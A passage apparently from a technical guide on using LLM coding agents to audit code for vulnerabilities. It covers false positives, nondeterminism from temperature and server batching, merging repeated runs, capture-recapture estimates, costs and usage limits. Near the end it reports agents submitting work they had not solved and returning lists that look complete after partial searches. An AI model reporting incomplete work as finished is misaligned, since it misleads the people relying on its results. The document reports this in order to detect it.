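However, 64 of the 68 models gave both functions in a pair the same verdict more often than chance would produce. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the verdict depends mostly on the text that both versions share. A repair may add one check to a long function and leave its purpose, names and most of its risky-looking operations unchanged.

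Training can encourage models to rely on these shared features. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026), models given extra training on vulnerable code learned its surface patterns and then flagged repaired functions that had the same patterns. Training them to write out their reasoning made them more stable. Security training did not help much in the larger test, where seven models with this training scored within 4 points of chance.

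Models may contain information about a repair without using it. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of 67 models to identify the vulnerable function in each pair. When the two functions were about the same length, the classifier was right for 78% of pairs in the typical model. For the six small models where they compared the classifier directly with the model's written verdicts, the verdicts ranked the pairs correctly only 50% to 57% of the time. But the classifier mainly detected code that a repair had added, and it did little better than chance when the repair removed code.

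These results probably understate what current agents can do. Some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, so nobody could judge them correctly without seeing that code. Cichoń and Dmitruk also used only one prompt and did not measure how well people did. In the hardware test described earlier, where the model also had a specification to compare with the code, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged nearly all the buggy designs and very few of the correct ones. Agents can also do more than read code. *SoK*, a November 2026 survey, reports that they have found, confirmed and repaired vulnerabilities in real software without human help.

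The pairs suggested earlier for the constructor rule can also test a single finding. If the reader adds `final` and the model still reports a violation in a new session, it probably did not base its first answer on whether a subclass could override the method.

### Fewer reports, fewer false alarms

A tool can reduce its false positives by reporting less, but it may then miss more real flaws. Of the 265 known vulnerabilities, Claude Code found 192 with 626 warnings, and Codex found 165 with 355. Claude Code found 27 more vulnerabilities but issued 271 more warnings, about ten for each extra vulnerability. Some of the warnings that matched no known vulnerability may describe real flaws that nobody has recorded.

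The same trade-off between fewer warnings and more missed flaws appears within a single tool, IRIS. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.4, IRIS's warnings about cross-site scripting (flaws that let an attacker insert code into a web page) fell from 149 to 82, and the number of known flaws it found fell from 11 to 5. The trade-off was much better for path traversal, where IRIS gave 76 fewer warnings and found only one fewer known flaw.

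Longer lists don't always contain more real flaws. On the 24 live projects, Claude Code issued three times as many warnings as Codex, but only 28 were correct, compared with 35 for Codex. The researchers think Claude Code often reports suspicious code before fully checking the path to it. They note that it used about 21 tool calls per warning, compared with about 32 for Codex. This evidence is limited because Codex made fewer calls in total, about 59 per project compared with 113. Codex may have been stricter about which suspicions to report.

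Telling a model to "report only what you are sure of" may change how readily it flags code without making it better at telling good code from bad. When the reader needs a complete list, it is safer to have the model put uncertain locations in a separate table, where the reader can still see them.

### Signs of a weak finding

The `Invoice` class from the previous section has a constructor that calls the private method `setup`, which calls the overridable method `loadDefaults`. Two tools might report it like this:

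> `Invoice.java`, line 3: The constructor calls `setup()`, which a subclass could potentially override.

> `Invoice.java`, line 3: The constructor calls `setup()`, which is `private` (line 5). `setup()` calls `loadDefaults()` on line 6. `loadDefaults()` is `protected` and not `final` (line 8), and `Invoice` is not `final`.

The first finding stops at the first call and does not mention the method's modifiers. This omission and the words "could potentially" suggest that the model never checked the method's declaration. The finding's argument is wrong because no subclass can override a private method, but the constructor does break the rule. A reader who rejects the finding on seeing `private` misses a real violation, and one who accepts it and adds `final` to `setup` leaves that violation in place.

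Models often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *Beyond True or False* reports that models such as Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had F1 scores of about 60% to 65% for their verdicts alone. The scores fell to between 29% and 50% when a correct verdict on vulnerable code counted only if the reasoning was also sound.

A security finding is weak if it names a dangerous operation but doesn't show how untrusted data could reach it. A claim that a function doesn't release memory or check a value should account for the function's callers, since one of them may do it instead. The finding should also mention any guard along the way, such as a check that returns early or a library function that makes the input safe, and explain why it isn't enough. If the explanation refers only to what a function's name suggests, the model may not have read the function.

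Sometimes a model's verdict contradicts its explanation. In one example from Ullah and colleagues, a version of Google's PaLM 2 detected that a check on user commands let through characters such as `|` and `&`, which made an attack possible, but then classified the code as safe.

A detailed path can still be wrong, but it gives the reader specific lines to check. In the Vim case, the two file names in the path, `gui_haiku.cc` and `gui_w32.c`, are enough to make a reader ask whether both functions can ever be part of the same program.

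## Running it again: why answers change and by how much

A programmer who doubts a list can ask the question again and compare answers. The answers often differ even when the code, the model and the wording are the same, as Claude Code's did on the constructor question. Some of this variation is deliberate, because language models normally generate words partly at random. The rest comes from how servers run the model, how an agent moves through the code, and what the provider changes between runs.

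### Random choice and temperature

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software around it converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If *z_i* is the score of token *i* and the vocabulary has *K* tokens, the formula is:

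```
probability of token i = e^(z_i / T) / (e^(z_1 / T) + e^(z_2 / T) + ... + e^(z_K / T))
```

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, apply it to an example with four possible tokens:

| Temperature | Score 2.5 | Score 1.35 | Score 1.0 | Score −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, the draw selects a token other than the highest-scoring one more than a third of the time, compared with about 13% at 0.5. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so software takes the highest-scoring token every time instead. This removes the deliberate randomness, but many chat products and coding agents don't let the user change the temperature.

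Random draws can also be repeatable. Computers make them with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. Some commercial services let customers set a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal note that providers may promise only to try to make results repeatable, because the machines behind the service can change.

An agent makes many of these draws while it searches a codebase. *Agentic Security* (2026), which describes automated security testing, reports that two customers rescanned unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. If each decision goes the same way twice with probability at most *q*, two runs of *L* decisions match completely with probability at most *q*<sup>*L*</sup>. With *q* = 0.99 and 500 decisions, that is under 1%. Halving the chance of a mismatch at each decision would raise it to about 8%, whereas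 having an ordinary program make 450 of the 500 decisions would raise it to about 61%. Two runs can take different steps and still return the same list, but a script that finds the constructors removes many chances for them to differ.

### Rounding on a shared server

An LLM often gives different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, when the answer should always be the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why.

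Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums. A server that runs the model for many people combines their requests into batches, and the batch size affects how it groups the additions. Other people's traffic can therefore shift a token's score slightly, which can change the token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

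Thinking Machines Lab points out that the calculations a model needs to answer a question normally don't depend on the order in which parallel processors finish their work. Engineers had often blamed that unpredictable order for changes in answers. Repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time. A server would also give the same answers if it received the same batch of requests twice, but a user doesn't control which requests other people send.

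To measure the effect, the lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to calculations that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

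Other developers soon built on this method and tried to reduce the slowdown it causes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that produces repeatable output in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs repeatable output can force the whole batch through slower calculations and cut the server's throughput by 56%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose own software uses consistent calculations throughout, with little loss of speed.

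The problem remains in standard settings. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on an SGLang server changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The repeatable modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while Xin and colleagues' method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

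Reusing stored work can also cause rounding differences. Servers often store their work on the beginning of a request and reuse it when a later request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines cases where this reuse changes the answer even though the server handles one request at a time. This problem probably affects agents often, since they resend a long and growing history at every step. A team that runs its own model can control most of these conditions, but a customer of a hosted service usually can't. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) got identical results from identical inputs by fixing the processor type, the software versions, the number format and the way it divided the model among processors.

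### How one early search changes the rest

Small differences matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because they can change which file the agent opens next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral 2 on 500 programming tasks. They used two agent programs and two temperature settings per model and ran each setup ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text.

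In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to `Paginator`, a class in the web framework Django. Two runs at a temperature of zero began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched only the file where it assumed the class would be, put the new method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and succeeded.

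Setting the temperature to zero delayed the divergence between runs but didn't prevent it. With one agent program, two DeepSWE-preview runs typically first differed at token 56 instead of token 5. The standard deviation of the model's success rate across repetitions was 1 percentage point at both settings. The success rate itself was much lower at zero, 20.4% compared with 31.4% at a temperature of 1, so a user who chooses zero for consistency may get worse answers. Devstral 2 did about equally well at zero and at its usual setting of 0.2. All three models are well behind those on sale in December 2026, but newer agents also choose each step based on the previous one.

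### Updates between runs

The provider may also update the model or change the servers that run it, and the user may not notice. The agent program can change too, and so can the code, if a colleague commits a fix between two runs. Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent any of these changes.

An update is easy to mistake for ordinary randomness. One way to tell them apart is to run the same small test, with planted violations, several times each month. If this month's runs largely agree with one another but differ from last month's, something has probably changed. It also helps to save the date, the commit and the exact versions of the model and agent with every answer, because old answers are hard to interpret without them.

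### Ten scans of Pillow

In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) used gpt-5-mini to scan an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times. An ordinary program first selected 8,115 calls that matched rules drawn from past vulnerabilities, and the model then judged whether each one was vulnerable. Every run received the same calls in the same small groups, so the differences between runs came from the model's judgement.

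The ten runs reported similar numbers of findings, between 125 and 147 each, but often at different locations. Together they listed 243 locations, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. The average run had 134 findings, or 55% of the combined list.

Even so, 93.1% of the candidates received the same verdict in all ten runs. Both results are possible because the model rejected nearly everything. In an average run it flagged 233 of the 8,115 candidates, or about 3%. These made up only 134 findings, since several candidates can share a location. Two runs could each flag 233 candidates, with none in common, and still agree on 94% of the verdicts. The 93.1% mostly reflects repeated agreement that code was harmless, but someone reading the tool's report sees only the flagged locations. A more useful measure for comparing tools is how much each tool's list of flagged locations overlaps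 from run to run.

The model flagged 509 candidates in some runs and rejected them in others. These came from only 153 of the 1,345 groups, each of which contained candidates from one file that matched the same rule. Verdicts within a group tended to change together, so a single doubtful judgement about a file can add or remove several findings at once. On the constructor question, a model that misread one shared helper method could drop every constructor that calls it.

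A single run also gave some indication of which findings would recur. When the model flagged a location more than once within a run, for example under different rules, the finding appeared in all ten runs 73.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for locations it flagged only once.

Wu and colleagues tested one project and did not check how many of the 243 locations were real vulnerabilities. Overlap between runs also depends on how the tool divides the work. When they ran a security scanner based on OpenAI's Codex ten times on the same code, its findings recurred much less often.

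### Repeated scans of web applications

Tal and colleagues tested repeatability on ten small JavaScript web applications. Five configurations of Claude models scanned each application five times with the same prompt, for 250 runs. Of the 158 findings that matched the reference set, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not match, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 in only one.

Repetition is therefore some evidence that a finding is real, but the scoring exaggerates the difference between matched and unmatched findings. Matching went by type alone, so a matched finding could point to a different line each time and still count as repeated, while an unmatched finding had to keep the same type, file and line. If a model reported an unmatched finding at line 40 in one run and line 41 in the next, it was counted as two findings that each appeared once.

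Snyk also has a commercial interest, since it sells the analyser that supplied the reference set, and the study recommends using such an analyser alongside a model. The largest project had fewer than 400 lines of JavaScript, so a model could read all of it and had little opportunity to take a different path through the code from one run to the next. Larger codebases would probably produce more variation.

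The number of unmatched findings and how often they recurred also varied by configuration. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced only 5 unmatched findings, all of which appeared in at least two runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60, of which 37 appeared in only one run.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on larger, real projects. These were four plugins for WordPress, a system for building websites. Each plugin had a known vulnerability and between about 12,000 and 352,000 lines of PHP code. Six models scanned every plugin with five prompts, and the researchers ran the whole experiment three times, producing 360 reports. They counted a model as consistent on a given plugin and prompt if it found the known vulnerability in all three runs or missed it in all three.

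| Model | Consistent combinations | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 85% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 63% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75% | 48% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 50% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 50% | 35% |

Qwen 3.5 found the vulnerability in exactly 7 of the 20 combinations in every run. But half of its combinations had mixed results across runs, so, as with Pillow, the total stayed the same while the individual results changed.

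A model can also score well on this measure by failing every time. In 90 runs, no model found the vulnerability in the Responsive Lightbox plugin. That plugin accounted for 5 of each model's 20 combinations, so it added 25 percentage points to every consistency score. Without it, the two Qwen models were consistent on only 5 of 15 combinations.

With 20 combinations per model, each combination is worth 5 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. Subscription limits forced Neef and colleagues to spread the work over several weeks. An update to one of the hosted models during that time could account for some of the changes in its answers.

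### Different models, different lists

Two models can disagree even more than two runs of the same model. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a November 2026 study in which the security company Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same code from three open-source projects. The models produced 446 findings. Echo removed duplicates, false positives and other unsuitable reports, which left 121 distinct potential issues. Only one of these was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and 100 were found by one.

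Low overlap between the models' lists doesn't require the models to have different strengths, although Echo concludes that different models lead their users to different weaknesses. Suppose the projects contained 288 issues and each model found a random sixth of them. On average, 100 issues would appear on one list, 20 on two lists and 1.3 on all three, which is almost exactly what Echo counted. No model would have found the other 167. This explanation is only rough, because the models did not find equal numbers of issues, but it shows how little overlap to expect when every search is far from complete.

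Models agree more when they don't have to decide where to look. On the 8,115 Pillow candidates, one gpt-5-mini run included 78% of GPT-5.5's findings, about the same as the 79% overlap between two gpt-5-mini runs. Ten gpt-5-mini runs together included 97% to 99% of the findings from GPT-5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. These models are all from OpenAI, which may make them more alike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged only 8 locations and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 36, so models can also differ in how readily they call code vulnerable.

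Some differences between models persist however often the user repeats the question. Vidoc Security's *we reproduced anthropics mythos findings with public models* describes tests in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried three times to find known bugs. Both found the FreeBSD and Botan bugs every time. Claude also found the OpenBSD bug every time, but GPT-5.4 never did. Someone using only GPT-5.4 would have seen three consistent results on OpenBSD and no sign of the bug.

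The software around the model also affects results. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, Claude Opus and Qwen 3.6 succeeded on opposite cases when they had to examine whole files. When the testers supplied individual functions instead, all three leading commercial models identified the right function and the kind of bug. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, changing the surrounding software affected results more than changing the model did. Vidoc and Semgrep both sell security tools, so they have an interest in showing that a model alone is not enough.

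### Combining the lists

For several runs to be comparable, each needs the same prompt, commit and model version, and a new session so that the model can't see its earlier answer. A script can then merge the lists of findings. It should match findings by file and by constructor or method name, because line numbers may be off by one in some runs.

To cover as many locations as possible, she can take the union of the lists, which contains everything that any run reported. If each run has a probability *p* of reporting a location, and the runs are independent, the probability that it appears at least once in *k* runs is:

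```
1 - (1 - p)^k
```

To have more confidence in each entry, she can take the intersection, which contains only what every run reported. A location appears there with a probability of *p* to the power *k*. Requiring two runs out of three is a compromise:

| Chance per run | At least once in 3 runs | At least once in 10 runs | In all 3 runs | In at least 2 of 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 73% | 97% |
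| 50% | 88% | 99.9% | 13% | 50% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | 0.8% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 0.01% | 0.7% |

These probabilities apply to mistakes too, so a false positive that appears in 20% of runs has an 89% chance of appearing in the union of ten. The union therefore suits someone who has time to check every entry. The intersection is shorter and usually cleaner, but if each run has a 90% chance of finding a real location, the intersection of three runs has a 27% chance of missing it. The user can instead keep the whole union, record how many runs reported each finding, and check the most frequent ones first.

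An average success rate is a poor substitute for *p*, because some locations are much easier to find than others. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, run with their second agent program, solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt. If every task had been equally difficult, five attempts would have solved 88% of them at least once and 0.5% every time. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. The model solved some tasks reliably and had almost no chance on others, so repetition helped much less than you would expect from the average.

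The benefit also shrinks with each run. On Pillow, a second run added 32 new locations on average and a third added 18, though each cost about as much as the first. Three runs found 76% of what ten runs found, and five found 86%.

### Estimating what is missing

The overlap between two runs can also help estimate how many locations both runs missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist marks the fish in one catch, releases them, and later checks how many fish in a second catch have marks. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that software inspectors have used the method to estimate how many defects remain, treating each inspector's list as a catch. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites a system called VSAT that applies it to security audits by language models.

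Suppose two runs report 40 findings each and have 30 in common. The second run found 30 of the first run's 40, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the locations, its 40 findings are three-quarters of the total:

```
estimated total = (findings in run 1 × findings in run 2) / findings in both
                = 40 × 40 / 30
                ≈ 53
```

The two lists contain 50 different locations, so by this estimate about three are missing. With small numbers, statisticians often add 1 to each of the three counts and subtract 1 from the result, which also gives about 53 here.

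The estimate assumes that the second run is just as likely to find a location that the first run missed as one that it found. Two runs of the same model rarely meet this condition. For example, if neither run searches for constructors without an access modifier, and there are 20 violations among them, the overlap doesn't change and the estimate stays at 53 when the true total is 73. The estimate is also too low when some locations are easier to find than others, because both runs tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap large.

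On Pillow, two average runs had about 134 findings each and shared about 102. Capture-recapture estimates a total of 176 from these figures, but ten runs found 243. Wu and colleagues used a method for larger numbers of runs, based on how many findings appear only once or twice. They estimated that gpt-5-mini would eventually flag about 302 of the candidate locations. That figure includes false positives, so it does not estimate how many vulnerabilities Pillow contains.

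False positives can make the estimate too high. If one list is complete and correct, and half the entries in the other are false, the formula gives twice the true total. A false positive that appears in both runs distorts the estimate less, but it is still counted as a real location. It is better to check both lists and remove the false entries before calculating. Even then, a large overlap between two runs of the same model is weak evidence that the list is complete.

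### Mistakes that repeat

An answer can be the same every time and still be wrong. Keeping only the findings common to all runs would not have removed the false SQL injection report that appeared in all 25 runs on one of Snyk's applications. Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort gave stable results on the largest application, but in all five runs it missed every path traversal flaw in the reference set, so combining the findings from those runs would not have added any of them.

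The vulnerability in Responsive Lightbox shows how a whole group of models can make the same mistake. The plugin escapes a visitor's text, replacing the characters that a browser could treat as code, but then rearranges the text, which can make it dangerous again. Neef and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that those that examined this code saw the escaping and concluded that an attack was impossible. The attack also requires a setting that is off by default, which may have led some models to skip the code. Running the same prompts again would probably produce the same conclusion.

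Repeating the scan also can't recover anything that an earlier step left out. The old version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that its developers later disclosed and fixed. Only five were among the 8,115 candidates that the model saw. A typical run reported one of the five, while ten runs together reported four. No run could report the other 16, because the selection program had never picked them or a filter had discarded them.

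Switching tools can find some vulnerabilities that rerunning the same tool misses. Wu and colleagues ran five combinations of model and scanning software on an old version of wolfSSL and checked the results against 64 vulnerabilities that its developers later fixed. The best combination found 33, and all five together found 43. All five missed the other 21, including four in assembly code and a header file that no tool in the test could parse.

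## Time, cost and runs that do not finish

Repeating a search multiplies its cost, and some searches never produce a list. When Nazari and colleagues uploaded code to Gemini 3 Pro, some runs ended without a response and they had to try again. Longer searches cost more and have more chances to go wrong.

### Where the time goes

A model can process its input tokens in parallel, but it has to write its output one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. An agent also has to wait for each tool to finish before it chooses the next step. On the 24 live projects in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 took an average of 13 minutes per project. In that time it made about 113 tool calls, one every 7 seconds, and wrote about 36,000 tokens. If the model wrote 60 tokens a second, writing took 10 of the 13 minutes.

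Waiting for human approval also slows runs. Claude Code often asked for permission to run system commands, and Nazari and colleagues checked each request by hand for privacy reasons. If ten of the 113 calls need approval and the programmer takes 30 seconds over each, a 13-minute run takes 18 minutes. If the run fails and she repeats it, she waits 36 minutes for one list. An agent that she leaves running overnight may stop at the first request and do nothing more until morning. Approving read-only commands such as text search in advance prevents most of these delays.

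### A history that grows at every step

A language model remembers nothing from one request to the next. At every step the agent program therefore sends the instructions, the question and all the earlier tool results again. If the first request has *S* tokens and each step adds *a* more, the total input over *n* steps is:

```
total input = n × S + a × n × (n - 1) / 2
```

Suppose the first request has 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. Over 100 steps the model receives 10.9 million tokens, although the session contains only about 210,000 tokens of distinct text. Over 200 steps it receives 41.8 million, nearly four times as many. Two separate sessions of 50 steps use 5.9 million in total, which is another reason to start a fresh session for each package.

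Caching makes long sessions affordable because the provider charges less for tokens when the server can reuse stored work. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 10.9 million tokens cost as much as 1.3 million at the normal price. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple agent with Sonnet 4.6 used about 1.1 million tokens per task, at an average cost of $0.64. At the model's full input price of $3 per million, the same tokens would have cost more than $3.

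Switching models mid-session loses this saving. Each model has its own cache, so the new model has to reprocess the whole conversation, according to ccclub's *Claude Code limits, explained* (2026), a guide based on Anthropic's documentation.

### Steps that add nothing

Hu and colleagues analysed 1,200 runs in which Claude Code and a simpler agent, Mini-SWE-Agent, tried to repair bugs. They looked for three kinds of waste: rereading code, writing a script nearly identical to an earlier one, and rerunning tests on unchanged code. At least one occurred in 79% of Claude Code's runs and about 97% of Mini-SWE-Agent's. The waste made up 7% of Claude Code's costs and 21% to 23% of Mini-SWE-Agent's, depending on the model.

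Rereading was the most common. Half of Claude Code's rereading followed a hand-off, when the main agent had to open code that a sub-agent had already explored and summarised.

Hu and colleagues then gave both agents CodeGraph, a tool that indexes a project's functions, calls and inheritance. Claude Code's rereading fell by more than 75%, but its average cost rose by 8% on one set of tasks, which was within the normal variation between runs, and by 12% on another. Each CodeGraph query returned at least eight times as many tokens as an ordinary search or file read. Claude Code also stopped handing exploration to sub-agents, which ran on a cheaper model.

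The agents seldom asked CodeGraph about calls, although answering the constructor question requires that information. Requests for a function's callers, the functions it calls, or the effects of changing it made up less than 2% of Claude Code's CodeGraph queries and 3% to 7% of Mini-SWE-Agent's. Most queries fetched source code. Fixing one bug may require less call information than listing every violation, but a user who wants to find indirect calls would be wise to request these queries explicitly.

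Seven general instructions worked better than the index. For example, Hu and colleagues told the agents to state what they expected to find before opening a file, to save test output instead of rerunning the test, and to change approach when repeated actions produced no new evidence. Costs fell by 8% to 42% in six of the eight combinations of agent, model and task set. The savings tended to exceed the cost of the removed waste itself, partly because an agent doesn't have to resend a result it never requested. In the example above, a 2,000-token result from step 10 adds 180,000 tokens of input by step 100.

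These experiments measured whether the agent repaired a bug. On a whole-codebase question, an agent told to read less might save money by missing locations, so such instructions are worth testing on planted violations first.

### What a whole search costs

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* measured time and cost per project for all its tools:

| Tool | Average cost | Highest cost | Average minutes | Most minutes |
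|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | $5.38 | $16.20 | 15 | 33 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | $9.67 | $45.48 | 13 | 50 |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | $2.02 | $5.82 | 36 | 122 |
| INFERROI (GPT-5.4) | $12.99 | $30.82 | 44 | 97 |
| KNighter (GPT-5.4) | $2.36 | $6.09 | 105 | 233 |
| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | $85.15 | $566.48 | 197 | 895 |
| RepoAudit (Claude Sonnet 3.5) | $172.77 | $1,247.66 | 65 | 313 |
| LLMDFA (GPT-5.4) | $58.29 | $110.41 | 1,504 | 3,460 |
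| LLMDFA (GPT-4) | $61.60 | $135.48 | 2,000 | 4,638 |
| CodeQL | – | – | 21 | 379 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | – | – | 61 | 123 |
| SpotBugs | – | – | 3 | 11 |
| Semgrep | – | – | 0.6 | 2 |

A search with a language model can be faster than one with a static analyser. Both general agents were faster on average than CodeQL and the Clang Static Analyzer, though much slower than SpotBugs and Semgrep.

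Run time depended far more on the workflow than on the model. With the same model, GPT-5.4, Codex averaged 15 minutes per project and LLMDFA averaged 25 hours. LLMDFA tries to follow every path from the places it flags as entry points for untrusted data, and a large program has very many such paths. It also ran on only six projects, two of which had more than five million lines, so the comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The extra time did not produce better results, since LLMDFA missed nearly all the known vulnerabilities it looked for.

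The agents' times are short partly because they decided when to stop. An agent that writes its list after reading a tenth of a project will finish sooner than an analyser that processes every file. CodeQL can also reuse its database for a second question about the same version of the code, whereas a new agent session starts over.

The dollar figures appear to leave out caching. Claude Code averaged 3.04 million input tokens and 36,000 output tokens, which comes to $9.67 at full prices of $3 and $15 per million. The same search would probably cost much less with caching. Output was about 1% of the tokens and 6% of the cost, but probably took most of the time.

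Claude Code cost $1.77 per warning and Codex cost $2.93, but Codex's warnings were more often correct. The cost per correct warning was about $8.30 for Claude Code and $3.70 for Codex, not counting the time people spend checking the warnings.

### Limits on use

A subscription's usage allowance can also run out. Claude Code had five-hour and weekly usage limits, and Nazari and colleagues could ask only about ten questions an hour. They estimate that each question took 1.08% of the weekly allowance, so their 182 questions used nearly two weeks' worth. At that rate, a programmer who ran every question three times to compare the lists could ask about 30 questions a week.

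Anthropic doubled its five-hour limits in May 2026 (Anthropic, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*). In September it raised the standard weekly limits by 25%, according to a company post that Reece (2026) quotes on his blog, but this replaced a temporary 50% increase, so users had 17% less than before. At the end of October it removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts on its $200 plan, now called Ultra, but left the weekly allowances unchanged (EconoTimes, *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*, 2026). The cheaper Pro and Max plans still have both limits. Ultra allows ten times as much weekly use as Pro, with a separate weekly cap on the Fable models (林, *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制*, 2026). In the same week as the October change, OpenAI doubled the Codex allowances on several of its more expensive plans (智东西, *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期*,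 2026).

The figure of ten questions an hour is therefore out of date, but nobody can calculate a new one from these announcements. ccclub notes that Anthropic does not publish a token quota, and that usage depends on the model and the length of the conversation. A user can make an estimate by searching one package and comparing the percentages that Claude Code's `/usage` command shows before and after. Customers who pay by the token have no weekly allowance, but their request rate is still limited.

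### Four ways to end without a complete list

Some agents keep working without learning anything new. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as repeating an earlier tool call with the same arguments and getting the same result. In its example, an agent had to count clusters of servers, using one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark it as visited. The agent searched three times without marking anything, so it got the same server each time.

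An agent may also loop because it can't settle a decision. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6 changed some Django code, after which one test still failed because it checked for the old behaviour. The agent kept reconsidering whether it was allowed to update the test. It reran one group of tests 22 times and another 18 times, without changing the code again, until it reached its step limit. You can recognise a loop by a log with many similar commands and no new files.

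Faults in the agent program can cause loops too. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that called the model again whenever the model requested another tool. The program added each web search to the history and had no limit on the number of calls. The researchers scanned 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 faults of this kind in 47 of them. The scan covered only faults visible in the source code, so it would not have counted indecision like that in the Django run.

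A timeout differs from a loop because the agent may still have been making progress. The log shows new files or findings until shortly before the end, followed by a message about a limit on time, steps or money. The search was larger than its budget, so raising the limit may be enough to finish it, whereas doing so for a loop only makes it more expensive.

Nazari and colleagues do not explain why Gemini returned empty responses. A server error could cause one, or the model could use its whole output allowance on reasoning before it begins the answer. A person will notice a blank screen, but a script that collects results from many runs may record it as an empty table, which would mean that the code has no violations.

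The hardest failure to notice is when the agent stops after searching only part of the code but returns a well-written list that looks complete, with no error message. It may have judged that it had searched enough, or something such as a missing file may have blocked it. If the answer doesn't mention the missing file, the user has no reason to suspect that the list omits every violation in that file.

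A submitted answer is weak evidence that the agent finished the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports 1,750 runs of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in 44% of them.

### Making an unfinished search visible

To detect an early stop, the user needs a list of what the search should cover. An ordinary program can make one before the agent starts, with a row for each file or, for MET05-J, each constructor. When the run ends, a script compares the list with the agent's log and writes a short report:

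```
status:                stopped at step limit
constructors to judge: 2,000
judged:                1,250
not judged:            750 (listed in remaining.csv)
files not read:        src/main/legacy/Import.java (unknown encoding)
```

The script should use the log of tool calls to determine which files the agent read, because the agent's own account may be wrong. It should count a file as read only if the agent opened all of it. A text search that returns nothing from a file shows only that the pattern did not match, and tools for opening files may return only the first part of a long file.

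A step limit should reflect the size of the job. An agent that judges five constructors per step needs 400 steps to judge 2,000 constructors. The 250-step limit that Hu and colleagues set for Mini-SWE-Agent would end that search after 1,250 constructors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 25 steps as an example hard limit and warns that such limits lose work on long tasks. Claude Code's average of 113 tool calls per project suggests that 25 steps would be far too few for this search.

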